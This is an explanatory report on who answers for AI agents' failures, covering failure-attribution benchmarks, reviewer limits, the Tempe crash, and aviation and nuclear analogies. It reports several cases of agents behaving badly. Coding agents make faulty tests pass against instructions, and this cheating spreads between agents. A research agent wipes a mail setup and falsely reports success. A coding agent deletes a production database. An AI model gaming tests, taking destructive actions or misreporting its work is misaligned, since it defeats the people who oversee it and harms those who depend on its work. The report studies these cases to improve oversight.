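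Organising the log helps much more with finding the step than with finding the agent. Luo and colleagues also gave the model the correct answer to each task in Who&When, but not in LongRCA. Giving it the answer may be fair in the haulier's case, where the wholesaler knows which company it should have paid, but in other cases nobody knows what the right result would have been.

Failures are hard to trace in long logs because the mistake happens early and the evidence is spread out. In LongRCA, the median failure has 48 steps after the one that caused it. The LongRCA results come from smaller, cheaper models, so they probably understate what the best models can do. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, published in September 2026, a method that made Claude Opus 4.8 keep searching raised its score from 0.47 to 0.61 out of 1 on 50 failures with very large logs.

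Some of the scores may overstate how well the models perform. *ReCast* (2026) describes one large test set, Who&When Pro, whose makers produced 12,326 failures, each by inserting a single error into a successful run. The makers therefore know the cause of each failure for certain, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in that set that give away the answer, and different flaws in two other sets.

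#### When there is no single culprit

The benchmarks usually define a step as decisive if correcting it would have rescued the task. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when several steps meet this definition, benchmarks count the earliest as the right answer. This is a reasonable way to score a test but a poor way to assign blame, since the earliest mistake may have been trivial and a later one reckless. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several valid explanations, and that models do better than earlier tests suggested once the scoring allows for this.

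At the wholesaler, the vendor's update and the disabled check were probably both decisive as the benchmarks define it, but neither appears as a step in Thursday's log because both changes were made earlier. A tool that read the log perfectly would identify the step where the payments sub-agent matched the names. That answer would be correct and useful to an engineer, but it would lead the investigator to the head of finance, who owns the agent, rather than to either of the people who had made the payment unsafe.

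Errors in the two kinds of attribution also compound. Suppose a tool picks the right agent 70% of the time, and the records lead from that agent to a person 77% of the time. If the two are independent, an investigator who relies on both will reach the right person in about 54% of failures. A human investigator can do better by checking the tool's answer, but this adds labor costs.

### A stranger's request

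*Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that wiped its owner's mail setup, an incident that is useful here because the researchers kept the conversations. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents had their own email accounts, access to a chat server, and almost unlimited control over the virtual machines they ran on. The researchers were trying to find out what could go wrong, so their results don't show how often such things happen.

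A researcher who wasn't the agent's owner emailed the agent a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. The agent then revealed that a secret existed, and the researcher asked it to delete the email. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for alternatives and suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved, and approved again when the agent asked a second time. The agent wiped its local mail setup and reported success, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software.

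A perfect record of the incident identifies two people. The researcher gave the instruction and confirmed it. The owner supplied the authority, because the agent could reset the account only with access the owner had given it. A standard delegation record might well name only the owner, who knew nothing about the request. Companies should therefore record who gave an instruction separately from whose authority the agent used. This difference didn't show in the wholesaler's case because the clerk both gave the instruction and supplied the authority.

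Having both names on record doesn't settle who is at fault. *Agents of Chaos* lists the researcher, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the software that gave the agent such wide powers, and the company that trained the model, without deciding which of them is responsible. The record narrows the dispute to what each of them should have done.

The case also shows the risk of relying on an agent's own account of events. The agent reported that the secret was gone when it wasn't. Another agent in the study mistook its own earlier messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself. Logs need to come from the systems that agents act on, such as the mail server or the bank, and not only from the agents.

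### Cheating that spreads between agents

With the mail setup, an investigator could at least start from one agent and one conversation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a kind of misconduct that agents pick up from each other. The 17 preregistered experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it played.

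Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The agent had instructions not to use any trick to get past the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required. In most conditions the agent could also read a shared record of its teammates' work, where an automatic check had marked each piece "accepted" or "rejected".

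When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped only somewhat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came before the check had accepted the cheat. After such a warning, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the cheat was already labeled "accepted".

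Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' work. In each network, one agent had orders to cheat and 64 had orders to be honest. On the first problem, cheating among the remaining 191 rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%.

The results vary a lot with the circumstances. No agent cheated on the second problem in the networks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat.

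Suppose each agent in such a network belonged to a different owner. After the last round, an investigator with a perfect record could identify the roughly 57 of 191 agents that had cheated, their owners, which neighbours each agent had seen, and where the cheating began. But the investigator couldn't tell which of those agents would have cheated without seeing another agent's cheat accepted. In one experiment, 44% of agents cheated with no accepted cheat in view and 96% with one, so roughly 44 of every 96 cheats in the exposed group would have happened without the exposure. Vaid could measure the effect of exposure only by comparing groups, and a company investigating one incident has no comparison group.

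A record of what the agents did would also leave out some of the people who mattered most, including whoever wrote the faulty test and whoever wrote the sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the 68 agents that saw only that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 that saw an empty record without it. In a real company, the person who wrote that sentence would not appear in any delegation chain, because no task passed through them. To find such people, a company has to log changes to its tests, instructions and settings, with names and dates, as carefully as it logs its agents' actions. At the wholesaler, such a log would have led to the administrator within minutes, no matter who was listed in the register as the agent's owner.

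## Whether a named owner can control the agents in their name

Even if the wholesaler's records let an investigator trace every payment to an agent and every agent to the head of finance, it might not be fair to make her answer for the payments. She would need enough knowledge to recognise a bad payment, time to look at it, and the power to stop it. Vincze (2026), in *Who's in control of your business?*, calls it "accountability theater" when a reviewer lacks the time, training or authority to challenge an AI's answer. Time is the easiest of the three to measure.

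### 120 checks for 10,000 actions

If a head of finance owns 200 agents and each takes 50 actions a day, her agents take 10,000 actions a day. If she spends six hours a day on reviews and three minutes on each, she can check 120 actions, or 1.2%. Checking them all would take 500 hours a day, the work of more than 80 people. These numbers are illustrative, and an owner with five such agents could check almost half of their actions.

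Companies therefore sort actions by risk. Suppose 20 of the day's 10,000 actions are harmful mistakes. If the head of finance picks her 120 at random, she will see a mistake about once every four days. Suppose instead that software flags 100 actions as risky, including 16 of the 20 mistakes. She reviews all 100 and uses her other 20 reviews on a random sample of the remaining 9,900. If she recognises every mistake she sees, she catches 16 a day.

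That is a big improvement, but four mistakes a day still get through, and her sample is so small that she would expect to find one only about every 124 days. Even if she finds no mistakes in the 600 unflagged actions she samples over 30 days, a standard rule of thumb puts the plausible upper limit on the error rate at 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%, which would still allow about 50 mistakes a day.

The results also depend on who sets the sorting rules. The check on near matches was a sorting rule, and the administrator switched it off. The head of finance could have carefully reviewed 120 payments on Thursday without seeing the one that should have gone to the haulier. Software that looks at one action at a time would also have missed three agents emptying the company's account on the Friday, because each payment was ordinary. Whoever decides what gets flagged may therefore have more control over the agents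 than the person who reviews the flagged items.

### Longer tasks

Three minutes may be enough to check an invoice, but agents are taking on much longer jobs. METR tracks this with a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published in November 2026, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

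If reviewing a task takes a twentieth of the time a person would need to do it, a one-hour task takes three minutes to review and a 27-hour task takes 81 minutes. The head of finance could finish four of the longer reviews a day. She would still check about the same share of the work, because each review covers more of it, but she would see each task only once it was finished, when an early mistake may have affected everything after it. If the trend continued for another year, time horizons would grow about tenfold, and one review would take her more than two days.

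METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and paying an invoice will remain a short job however good agents get, so the trend matters most to people who own coding or research agents, though automatic tests can do much of the checking for code. Reid and colleagues expect a related problem when agents work together: the demand for oversight can outgrow people's ability to intervene.

### What reviewers miss

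The sum assumed that the head of finance recognises every mistake she looks at. Experiments suggest that she wouldn't, especially if the agent is usually right.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. Half the doctors got sound advice throughout. The others got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%, although all had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The experiment shows how much worse the doctors did with flawed advice than with sound advice, but not whether they would have done better with no advice.

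Experience helps more than a course, but even experienced people miss many errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were correct 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were correct 82% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. The head of finance knows her suppliers, so she might do well at spotting a strange bank account and badly at spotting problems with how the agent works.

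Reviewers also miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A reviewer could therefore catch a smaller share of an agent's mistakes as the agent becomes more reliable, though the total number of mistakes that get through might still fall.

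The evidence on fatigue is mixed. In a 1948 laboratory study, Norman Mackworth found that people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed noticeably more of them after the first half-hour. But in 2016 Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported a trial of nearly 1.2 million women who had breast screening in England, where two people read each batch of scans. For half of the women, the second reader worked through the batch in reverse order, so that the two readers wouldn't both be tired when they reached the same scan. This made practically no difference to how many cancers they found. The readers were trained specialists working through fairly short batches. A company could organise reviews of its agents in the same way, but this would be harder if the reviews had to fit around somebody's main job.

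### Limits, planted errors and undoing

One remedy is to limit how much each person may review. In American laboratories that screen cervical smears, federal rules allow one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, and a supervisor sets a lower limit for anyone whose work calls for it. Someone must also recheck at least 10% of the cases first judged normal. Under a similar rule, the head of finance would stop at 120 reviews and the remaining flagged payments would wait until the next day. The limit works only if it also slows the agents down, because if unreviewed payments still go out at six o'clock, it protects only the head of finance.

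Another remedy is to plant errors. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screeners whether they spotted them. The wholesaler could slip fake invoices with nearly matching names into the queue, as long as the system could not pay them. Planted errors also give reviewers more mistakes to find, which may keep them more alert. A small test doesn't prove much, though. If the head of finance catches 15 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Whoever plants the errors can also test only for mistakes they have thought of.

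A second AI system can also do some of the reading. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported that models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than contractors paid to review it, but that the models also flagged problems that didn't exist. Contractors working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports. A second system can therefore help an owner oversee more work, provided she still looks at some invoices herself and doesn't end up approving whatever that system has approved.

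The power to stop an agent doesn't help if the harm is done in seconds, so the power to undo its actions may matter more. If every payment to a new account waited 24 hours, the head of finance could cancel a bad one the next morning, but somebody would have to notice it in time. The haulier didn't phone until five days after the payment, so the delay would have helped only if someone at the wholesaler had been checking.

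### The moral crumple zone

Elish took the term "moral crumple zone" from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it, while the nearest human takes the blame. Her main examples were the Three Mile Island accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She argued that public accounts of both concentrated on the operators' mistakes and gave too little weight to the systems that had shaped what the operators could see and do.

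#### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if necessary. In November 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and looked up only about a second before the crash.

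The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving. A few months earlier, Uber had also cut its test crews from two people to one. It had cameras in the cars but rarely checked what its operators were doing.

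The investigators gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. In particular, the company had done too little about complacency, the well-known tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

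Prosecutors decided in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She had a brake pedal and a simple duty, so holding her responsible for neglecting it wasn't unfair. But she didn't disable the emergency braking or remove the second operator, and nobody who made those decisions was charged. The case should worry anyone whose job is to watch an agent all day and step in perhaps twice a year.

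### Workers who answer for decisions they didn't make

Vasquez could at least have stopped the car, but some workers have to answer for AI systems without any comparable power. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in the United States who had used such systems at work for at least three months: six doctors, five bank employees, and five people whose schedules, hiring decisions or other work an AI system helped to direct. Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about an hour and a half, and included a demonstration of the system.

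The doctors used AI for suggestions, but they made the final decision and answered for it. The bank employees had no such authority. Software approved or refused loans, and the employees had to tell the customer. One said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Another described two customers who were friends and in very similar situations, but got opposite answers. He could only apologize. Two branch managers had seen loans refused because of bankruptcies that followed a medical problem or a natural disaster, and they had little or no way to enter these circumstances into the system.

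Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority to decide has moved to the AI. In the terms used for the haulier's case, the bank employees answered for the refusals without having caused them. This may be fair, since somebody has to talk to the customer, but an explanation is of little use if the person giving it doesn't know the reasons and can't correct a mistake.

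The third group could sometimes overrule the system, but doing so took effort and goodwill. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made its recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". An agent's owner could be in a similar position. If the head of finance stops the payments agent, suppliers complain and colleagues ask why, but nobody asks her to justify letting it run until something goes wrong.

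The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Lee and colleagues chose the three fields for contrast, and each role the AI played appeared mostly in one field, so the difference between doctors and bank employees may have as much to do with medicine and banking as with AI. They didn't interview customers or the managers who bought the systems. The study also included software that followed fixed rules, so some of the systems may have been too simple to count as agents in this report.

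However, SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a similar finding by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić, who spent several years observing companies in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. Employers there also expected workers to defend decisions an AI had made. When workers could no longer learn from the people they were explaining decisions to, the duty to explain tended to turn into pressure to accept the AI's answer. This suggests that a named owner who has to defend an agent in every meeting may become reluctant to admit that it is faulty.

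#### The responsibility cascade

SmarterArticles also discusses an article in the journal *Digital Society* that proposes a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of an agent's work. The article is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

The wholesaler's invoice job could work this way. The person who set up the invoice reader can say that it read the name correctly. The person who set up the matching step can say that it passed on the closest match, and the person who set up the payments step can say that it paid the account it was given. All three are telling the truth, but each feels a little less responsible for the haulier.

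Distributed responsibility can occur alongside a moral crumple zone, where blame collects on one person, even though the two look like opposites. If the people behind the individual steps feel the result has little to do with them, a company under pressure to explain it will look for a name and find the owner's in the register.

### PocketOS: who was in charge, and who set the conditions

Jer Crane, who founded and ran the car rental software company PocketOS, was clearly in charge when a coding agent deleted its live database on 24 April 2026. His first-hand account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, written about 30 hours later, blames Cursor, which makes the coding tool, and Railway, the cloud provider. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the same deletion command, so PocketOS and Railway agree on what the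 agent sent.

Several earlier decisions had made that command possible and its effects so serious.

| Condition | Who set it | Could Crane have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could read a file containing an access token | Crane created the token and PocketOS stored it there | Yes, by keeping it somewhere else |
| The token, meant for managing web addresses, could also delete databases | Railway | No, because Railway didn't offer tokens with narrower powers |
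| The deletion took effect at once, without confirmation | Railway | No |
| Railway's backups were on the same storage volume as the data | Railway, which said so in its documentation | Yes, by keeping another copy elsewhere |
| Only written instructions told the agent to avoid destructive actions | Cursor and PocketOS | Partly, by limiting what the agent could reach |

Crane says that Railway gave no warning of how powerful the token was, and that he would never have stored it had he known. That is a fair defence on the token but a less convincing one on the backups, because a company that depends on its data should keep a copy elsewhere, whatever its provider promises. He also treats the agent's written "confession" as evidence of why it acted. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That may be true, but a model can produce a plausible explanation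 of its behaviour without a reliable record of the cause.

Brinsa suggests separating the developer, who sets an agent's default behaviour, from the deployer, who gives it access, and the user, who makes the request. Railway fits none of these roles, yet it ran the service that the agent acted on and controlled two of the most important conditions. An owner's register at PocketOS could have listed Crane as the agent's owner, but it would not have covered Railway's tokens.

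Crane had complete authority over his company, but he couldn't use it to stop a deletion that took nine seconds. He contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but by then his most recent usable backup was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from his customers, mostly car rental firms, which had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

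Railway later recovered the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, customers already had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's website, but deletions through its programming interface, which the agent used, were immediate. Railway then extended the 48-hour window to both. Because Crane noticed the loss so quickly, the window would probably have limited the incident to a few hours of inconvenience, but only Railway could add it.

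### Is a powerful owner still a scapegoat?

In September 2026 MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked their panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that of the 29 who replied, 72% agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed to some degree, and 10% were neutral. Panellist Amit Shah, the chief executive of Instalily.ai, said that calling agents autonomous decision makers allowed "blame laundering with better vocabulary".

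The vote is about whether people should treat agents as decision-makers, not which human should answer for them. The accompanying article recommends naming an accountable human for every decision and also governing the whole system, including the developers and the company that deploys the agent. SmarterArticles sees a tension between these recommendations because naming someone is much easier than governing a system well. They are compatible as long as nobody assumes that the person named to explain and repair a failure is also to blame for it.

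Supporters of named ownership respond to the worry about scapegoats by arguing that owners are not moral crumple zones if they have real power and are judged only on whether they took reasonable steps. British banking regulators already judge senior managers by that standard.

The Tempe crash supports the reply, provided the owner is senior enough. Vasquez couldn't have restored the second operator or turned the emergency braking back on. A person responsible for the whole test programme could have done both, and would have had to explain why the company hadn't. The investigators found that Uber's self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager at the time. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that accidents come from whole systems and that much work on AI safety shifts responsibility onto front-line developers and users, but they still recommend dedicated, high-level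 safety posts.

The bank employees would fail the test of real power, so it would be wrong to name any of them as the owner of the lending software. The bank should name whoever can change the lending rules. It should also give its front-line staff reasons they can pass on and a way to send unusual cases to that person.

Crane partly meets the standard. It was reasonable to expect him to keep a separate backup, and much less reasonable to expect him to discover the token's hidden permissions. The standard therefore divides his responsibility sensibly, but it leaves the rest with Railway, where a PocketOS owner has no authority.

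For the head of finance with 200 agents, reasonable steps would mean deciding which payments the software must flag, requiring her approval before anyone switches off a check, testing the reviewers with planted errors, and asking for more reviewers or fewer agents when the queue gets too long. She couldn't reasonably be expected to read 10,000 actions a day. If she had taken these steps and the administrator had switched off the check anyway, she would have a good defence.

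The head of finance would still need someone fair to judge whether she took reasonable steps. In British banking an outside regulator decides this, and the manager can take the case to an independent tribunal. In most companies the judge would be her own boss, who might have turned down her request for more reviewers. She would be safer if the company kept a record of what she had asked for and who had refused it.

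## How far the aviation and nuclear arrangements apply to AI agents

Airlines and nuclear plants spread responsibility over many roles and still know who decides at any given moment. They do this under conditions that AI agents mostly lack, although a company can create some of them for the agents it runs itself.

| Condition | Aviation and nuclear power | AI agents | Could one firm create it for its own agents? |
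|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed staff | Pilots and reactor operators hold personal licences | Anyone can supervise an agent | Yes, with its own training and tests |
| Few, long-lived units | A reactor may run for sixty years | One design may have thousands of copies, some lasting minutes | Partly, by registering designs instead of copies |
| Tested procedures | Crews rehearse the same emergencies for years | An update can change the agent overnight | Partly, by testing each version before use |
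| Stable boundaries | Each controller has a fixed block of airspace | An agent may call on a new service in the middle of a task | Yes, by listing the services it may use |
| Decisions at human speed | Crews often have minutes or hours | An agent can delete a database in seconds | Only by making the agent wait |
| A strong regulator | It can ground a fleet or close a plant | No authority licenses a payments agent | No, though directors can let an internal auditor stop agents |
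| Compulsory investigation | Outside investigators examine serious accidents | The companies involved usually investigate themselves | Partly, by hiring outsiders |

The second column describes the industries at their best. At Überlingen the procedures contradicted each other, and at Fukushima the regulator was weak.

The difference in numbers between reactors and agents matters a great deal. The United States has fewer than a hundred power reactors, each with a crew of about a dozen on shift. A head of finance with 200 agents oversees more than twice as many units without a crew.

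Tested procedures may be the hardest condition to meet. Pilots can rehearse an engine failure because engines fail in much the same ways from year to year. But *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent combines tools, sub-agents and outside data while it works, so the circumstances behind an incident may never have existed during testing. Kroll and colleagues reply that ordinary software has always surprised its makers too. In 2024, for example, a faulty update to a popular security program disrupted transport networks and financial markets.

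Both industries already leave some urgent decisions to machines, so the speed of AI agents is less of an obstacle than it may seem. A reactor can shut itself down within seconds, and pilots must obey a collision warning even when it contradicts a controller's orders. In both cases, people decided in advance when the machine would take priority. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes something similar for AI in power grids and other essential services. Software would balance electrical loads alone, within fixed limits, because people can't react in milliseconds. People would supervise routine maintenance and could take over if needed. They would also have to approve high-consequence steps such as restoring service, and in a crisis they would set the goals and limits themselves. The proposal is sensible, but the paper gives no test results.

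### What researchers have done with the nuclear comparison

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works and argues that the comparison can still be useful despite the many missing conditions. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works that used nuclear history, strategy or institutions to make recommendations about AI, then checked their reference lists for more.

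Much of this literature deals with weapons, treaties and rivalry between states. Hatz sorts it into four areas: the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only the work on domestic regulation comes close to the question of who should answer for a payments agent. That work is fairly recent and rather optimistic. Its proposals include requiring developers to prove in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, and having companies decide beforehand which events they must report.

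Hatz finds three uses of the comparison that don't require AI to be much like nuclear technology:

- It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals behave.
- It offers warnings from failures. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, partly because the plan seemed to preserve America's lead.
- It makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments once took equally ambitious ones seriously.

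Scholars disagree most about whether anyone could check compliance. Some want an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Critics answer that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules and that software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Mauricio Baker thinks inspectors could check compliance if they concentrated on computer chips. Scholars also disagree about secrecy. Some early atomic scientists favoured it, but several authors think it did little good or some harm.

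The review shows how authors have used nuclear history, but not that their proposals would work. Hatz also excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, which probably removed some outright critics of the comparison.

Kierans and colleagues describe a similar disagreement about applying the controls of high-risk industries in general to AI. Some writers would transfer the controls with minor changes. Others have found that hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medicine reveal problems in machine-learning systems, but work only if monitoring continues after launch. Kierans and colleagues prefer to match each tool to the kind of harm it handles best, which is a good reason to examine the industries' controls separately.

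### Five devices

#### A lead party that can't pass on its duty

A nuclear operator stays responsible for safety whatever its contractors do. According to Kierans and colleagues, it is even liable for harm that outsiders cause if its security was inadequate. Under such a rule, the wholesaler would be liable for a payment that a criminal obtained by hiding instructions in an invoice if the wholesaler's precautions were inadequate.

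Applying this arrangement to agents would require a law that identifies the lead party before anything goes wrong. The lead party would also need enough money to pay claims and enough expertise to check its suppliers. Expertise is the difficult part, because a small wholesaler can't examine a vendor's model the way a nuclear operator can test a pump.

Britain has adopted this kind of arrangement for self-driving vehicles, though the scheme isn't fully in force. No government seems to have tried it for AI agents that do office work. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot without any licensing scheme, so courts can achieve part of the same effect through ordinary law.

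#### One decision-maker at any moment

Only one controller directs the aircraft in each block of airspace. A program can enforce this kind of rule on agents more strictly than people can, by granting requests one at a time.

Suppose the wholesaler's account holds €200,000 on the morning when three agents draw on it. The treasury agent moves €80,000 and the purchasing agent pays out €50,000, which leaves €70,000 for wages of €90,000. Now suppose a single program controls the account and has already reserved the wages, so only €110,000 is available. After the treasury agent takes its €80,000, the program rejects the purchasing agent's request for €50,000 because only €30,000 is left.

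Database programmers have used locks and reservations like this for decades. The consultation for the Australian government found that many customer-facing systems run only one agent at a time, so they already have something like the device. There appear to be no published figures on how many failures the device prevents among agents. A company still has to decide that wages take priority and choose who may overrule the program.

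#### Acknowledged handover

When a computer acknowledges a message, this usually shows only that the message arrived. An air traffic controller who accepts an aircraft has also checked that it is the right one.

Agents could do something similar if the receiving agent had to send back the details of the task and an ordinary program compared them with the original order. The sending agent would keep the task until the two matched. If the payments sub-agent had sent back the wrong company's account number, the program would have blocked the haulier's €40,000 payment.

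Handing a task from an agent to a person is harder because the person needs time to understand it. Under ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international standard on controlling AI systems, the controller need not be human. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that people often can't observe or interpret changes inside a system quickly enough to intervene. A second program may therefore have to pause the agent while a person reads the file.

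Companies have tried parts of these arrangements. Some reduce an agent's permissions at each handoff, and Microsoft's system automatically transfers a departing sponsor's agents to a manager. No published trial seems to have compared agents that must acknowledge a handoff with agents that don't have to.

#### Operating limits that force a stop

Companies have tried this approach more than any other. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI models in use and found that fifteen, including rate limits and off-switches, rely on tools that major providers already offer. The rating concerns availability, and the paper found much weaker protection against a capable opponent.

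Someone still has to decide when to use an off-switch. Kroll and colleagues describe how large internet companies settle this in advance with an *error budget*. If a service must work 99.9% of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, the company delays new features. Managers can usually override the rule, but they have to justify doing so in a written review. Kroll and colleagues think budgets work because leaders commit themselves before they are under pressure to launch.

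The wholesaler could allow its payments agent one wrong payment in 10,000. At 50,000 payments a month, the agent would lose its right to pay without approval after five mistakes. But the haulier didn't phone for five days, and the agent would make more than 8,000 payments in that time. The limit should therefore also count things the company can see immediately, such as near matches between names. Nuclear limits also work this way, since a deadline starts when a generator fails, long before there is an accident.

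The company also has to define a safe way for an agent to stop. An agent that stops after withdrawing money from one account but before depositing it in another could leave the accounts in a worse state than if it had finished.

Error budgets have a good record of keeping websites running, which is in a company's own interest. They may work less well when the harm falls on outsiders, and Kroll and colleagues accept that companies may then need pressure from regulators.

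#### Protected incident reporting

An engineer who reports her own mistake needs to know who will read the report and whether she could lose her job over it. According to Ansari, the legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis argued in 2026 that the EU should add two principles from aviation to the AI Act. Reporting would be separate from liability, and independent authorities would investigate incidents. Ansari adds that if the same body runs, regulates and investigates a system, it may suppress reports or use them for political ends.

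The present rules are some way from this. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission lists accountability among the aims of the rule, alongside early detection of risks, so a company that files a report may be supplying evidence against itself. The provider also investigates its own incident. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds no specific duty for the provider to report the result, though it notes that the authorities have wide powers to investigate for themselves. The reporting duty formally applies from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, so it is too early to judge the rule.

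Other countries have done less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 entries on serious-incident reporting, and 78 of them record that no rule exists. Only three provisions set both a deadline and a penalty, and two of those come from the EU.

A useful report on an agent also needs more detail than most reports on software. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts and concluded that it should cover the agent's memory and everything that changed that memory, its tools and permissions, and its messages to other agents. An attacker who alters an agent's memory gradually might go unnoticed for longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs.

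The nearest thing to a trial of these arrangements for AI agents is voluntary. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. OpenAI had already cooperated with an outside investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, but *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) calls for developers to report such incidents, and their attempts to fix them, to an independent body.

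Researchers are also collecting incident reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) cites aviation as a precedent and requires each entry to describe how the agent failed. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites NASA's confidential aviation reporting scheme as one way to encourage people to report incidents. Nobody has yet shown that reporting reduces repeated failures among agents.

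### Copying the organisation chart

Critics think that companies borrowing these devices one by one overlook how aviation and nuclear power became safe. Aviation gave collision warnings clear priority after Überlingen, and American regulators set minimum reactor crews after Three Mile Island. Each rule followed an accident and an expensive investigation, and was backed by a regulator that could close a business. Kroll and colleagues quote an engineers' saying that "checklists are written in blood". A company that copies the posts onto its own organization chart does not gain the experience that taught people in those industries to take them seriously.

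Kroll and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this view. They list six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn from disasters:

- Organisations underestimate risks.
- They reward growth and speed over safety.
- They work in a permanent rush.
- They discourage bad news.
- They assume that safe parts make a safe whole.
- They push responsibility down to operators and users.

Silicon Valley Bank had a risk department, but when the bank's own test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt it badly, the department changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank collapsed after losses connected with rising rates. Experiments on teams suggest a similar weakness in another popular remedy, appointing someone to argue against the group. This has little effect when colleagues know that the objections are a formality. Kroll and colleagues warn managers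 against treating a safety culture as something they can install, like an operating system.

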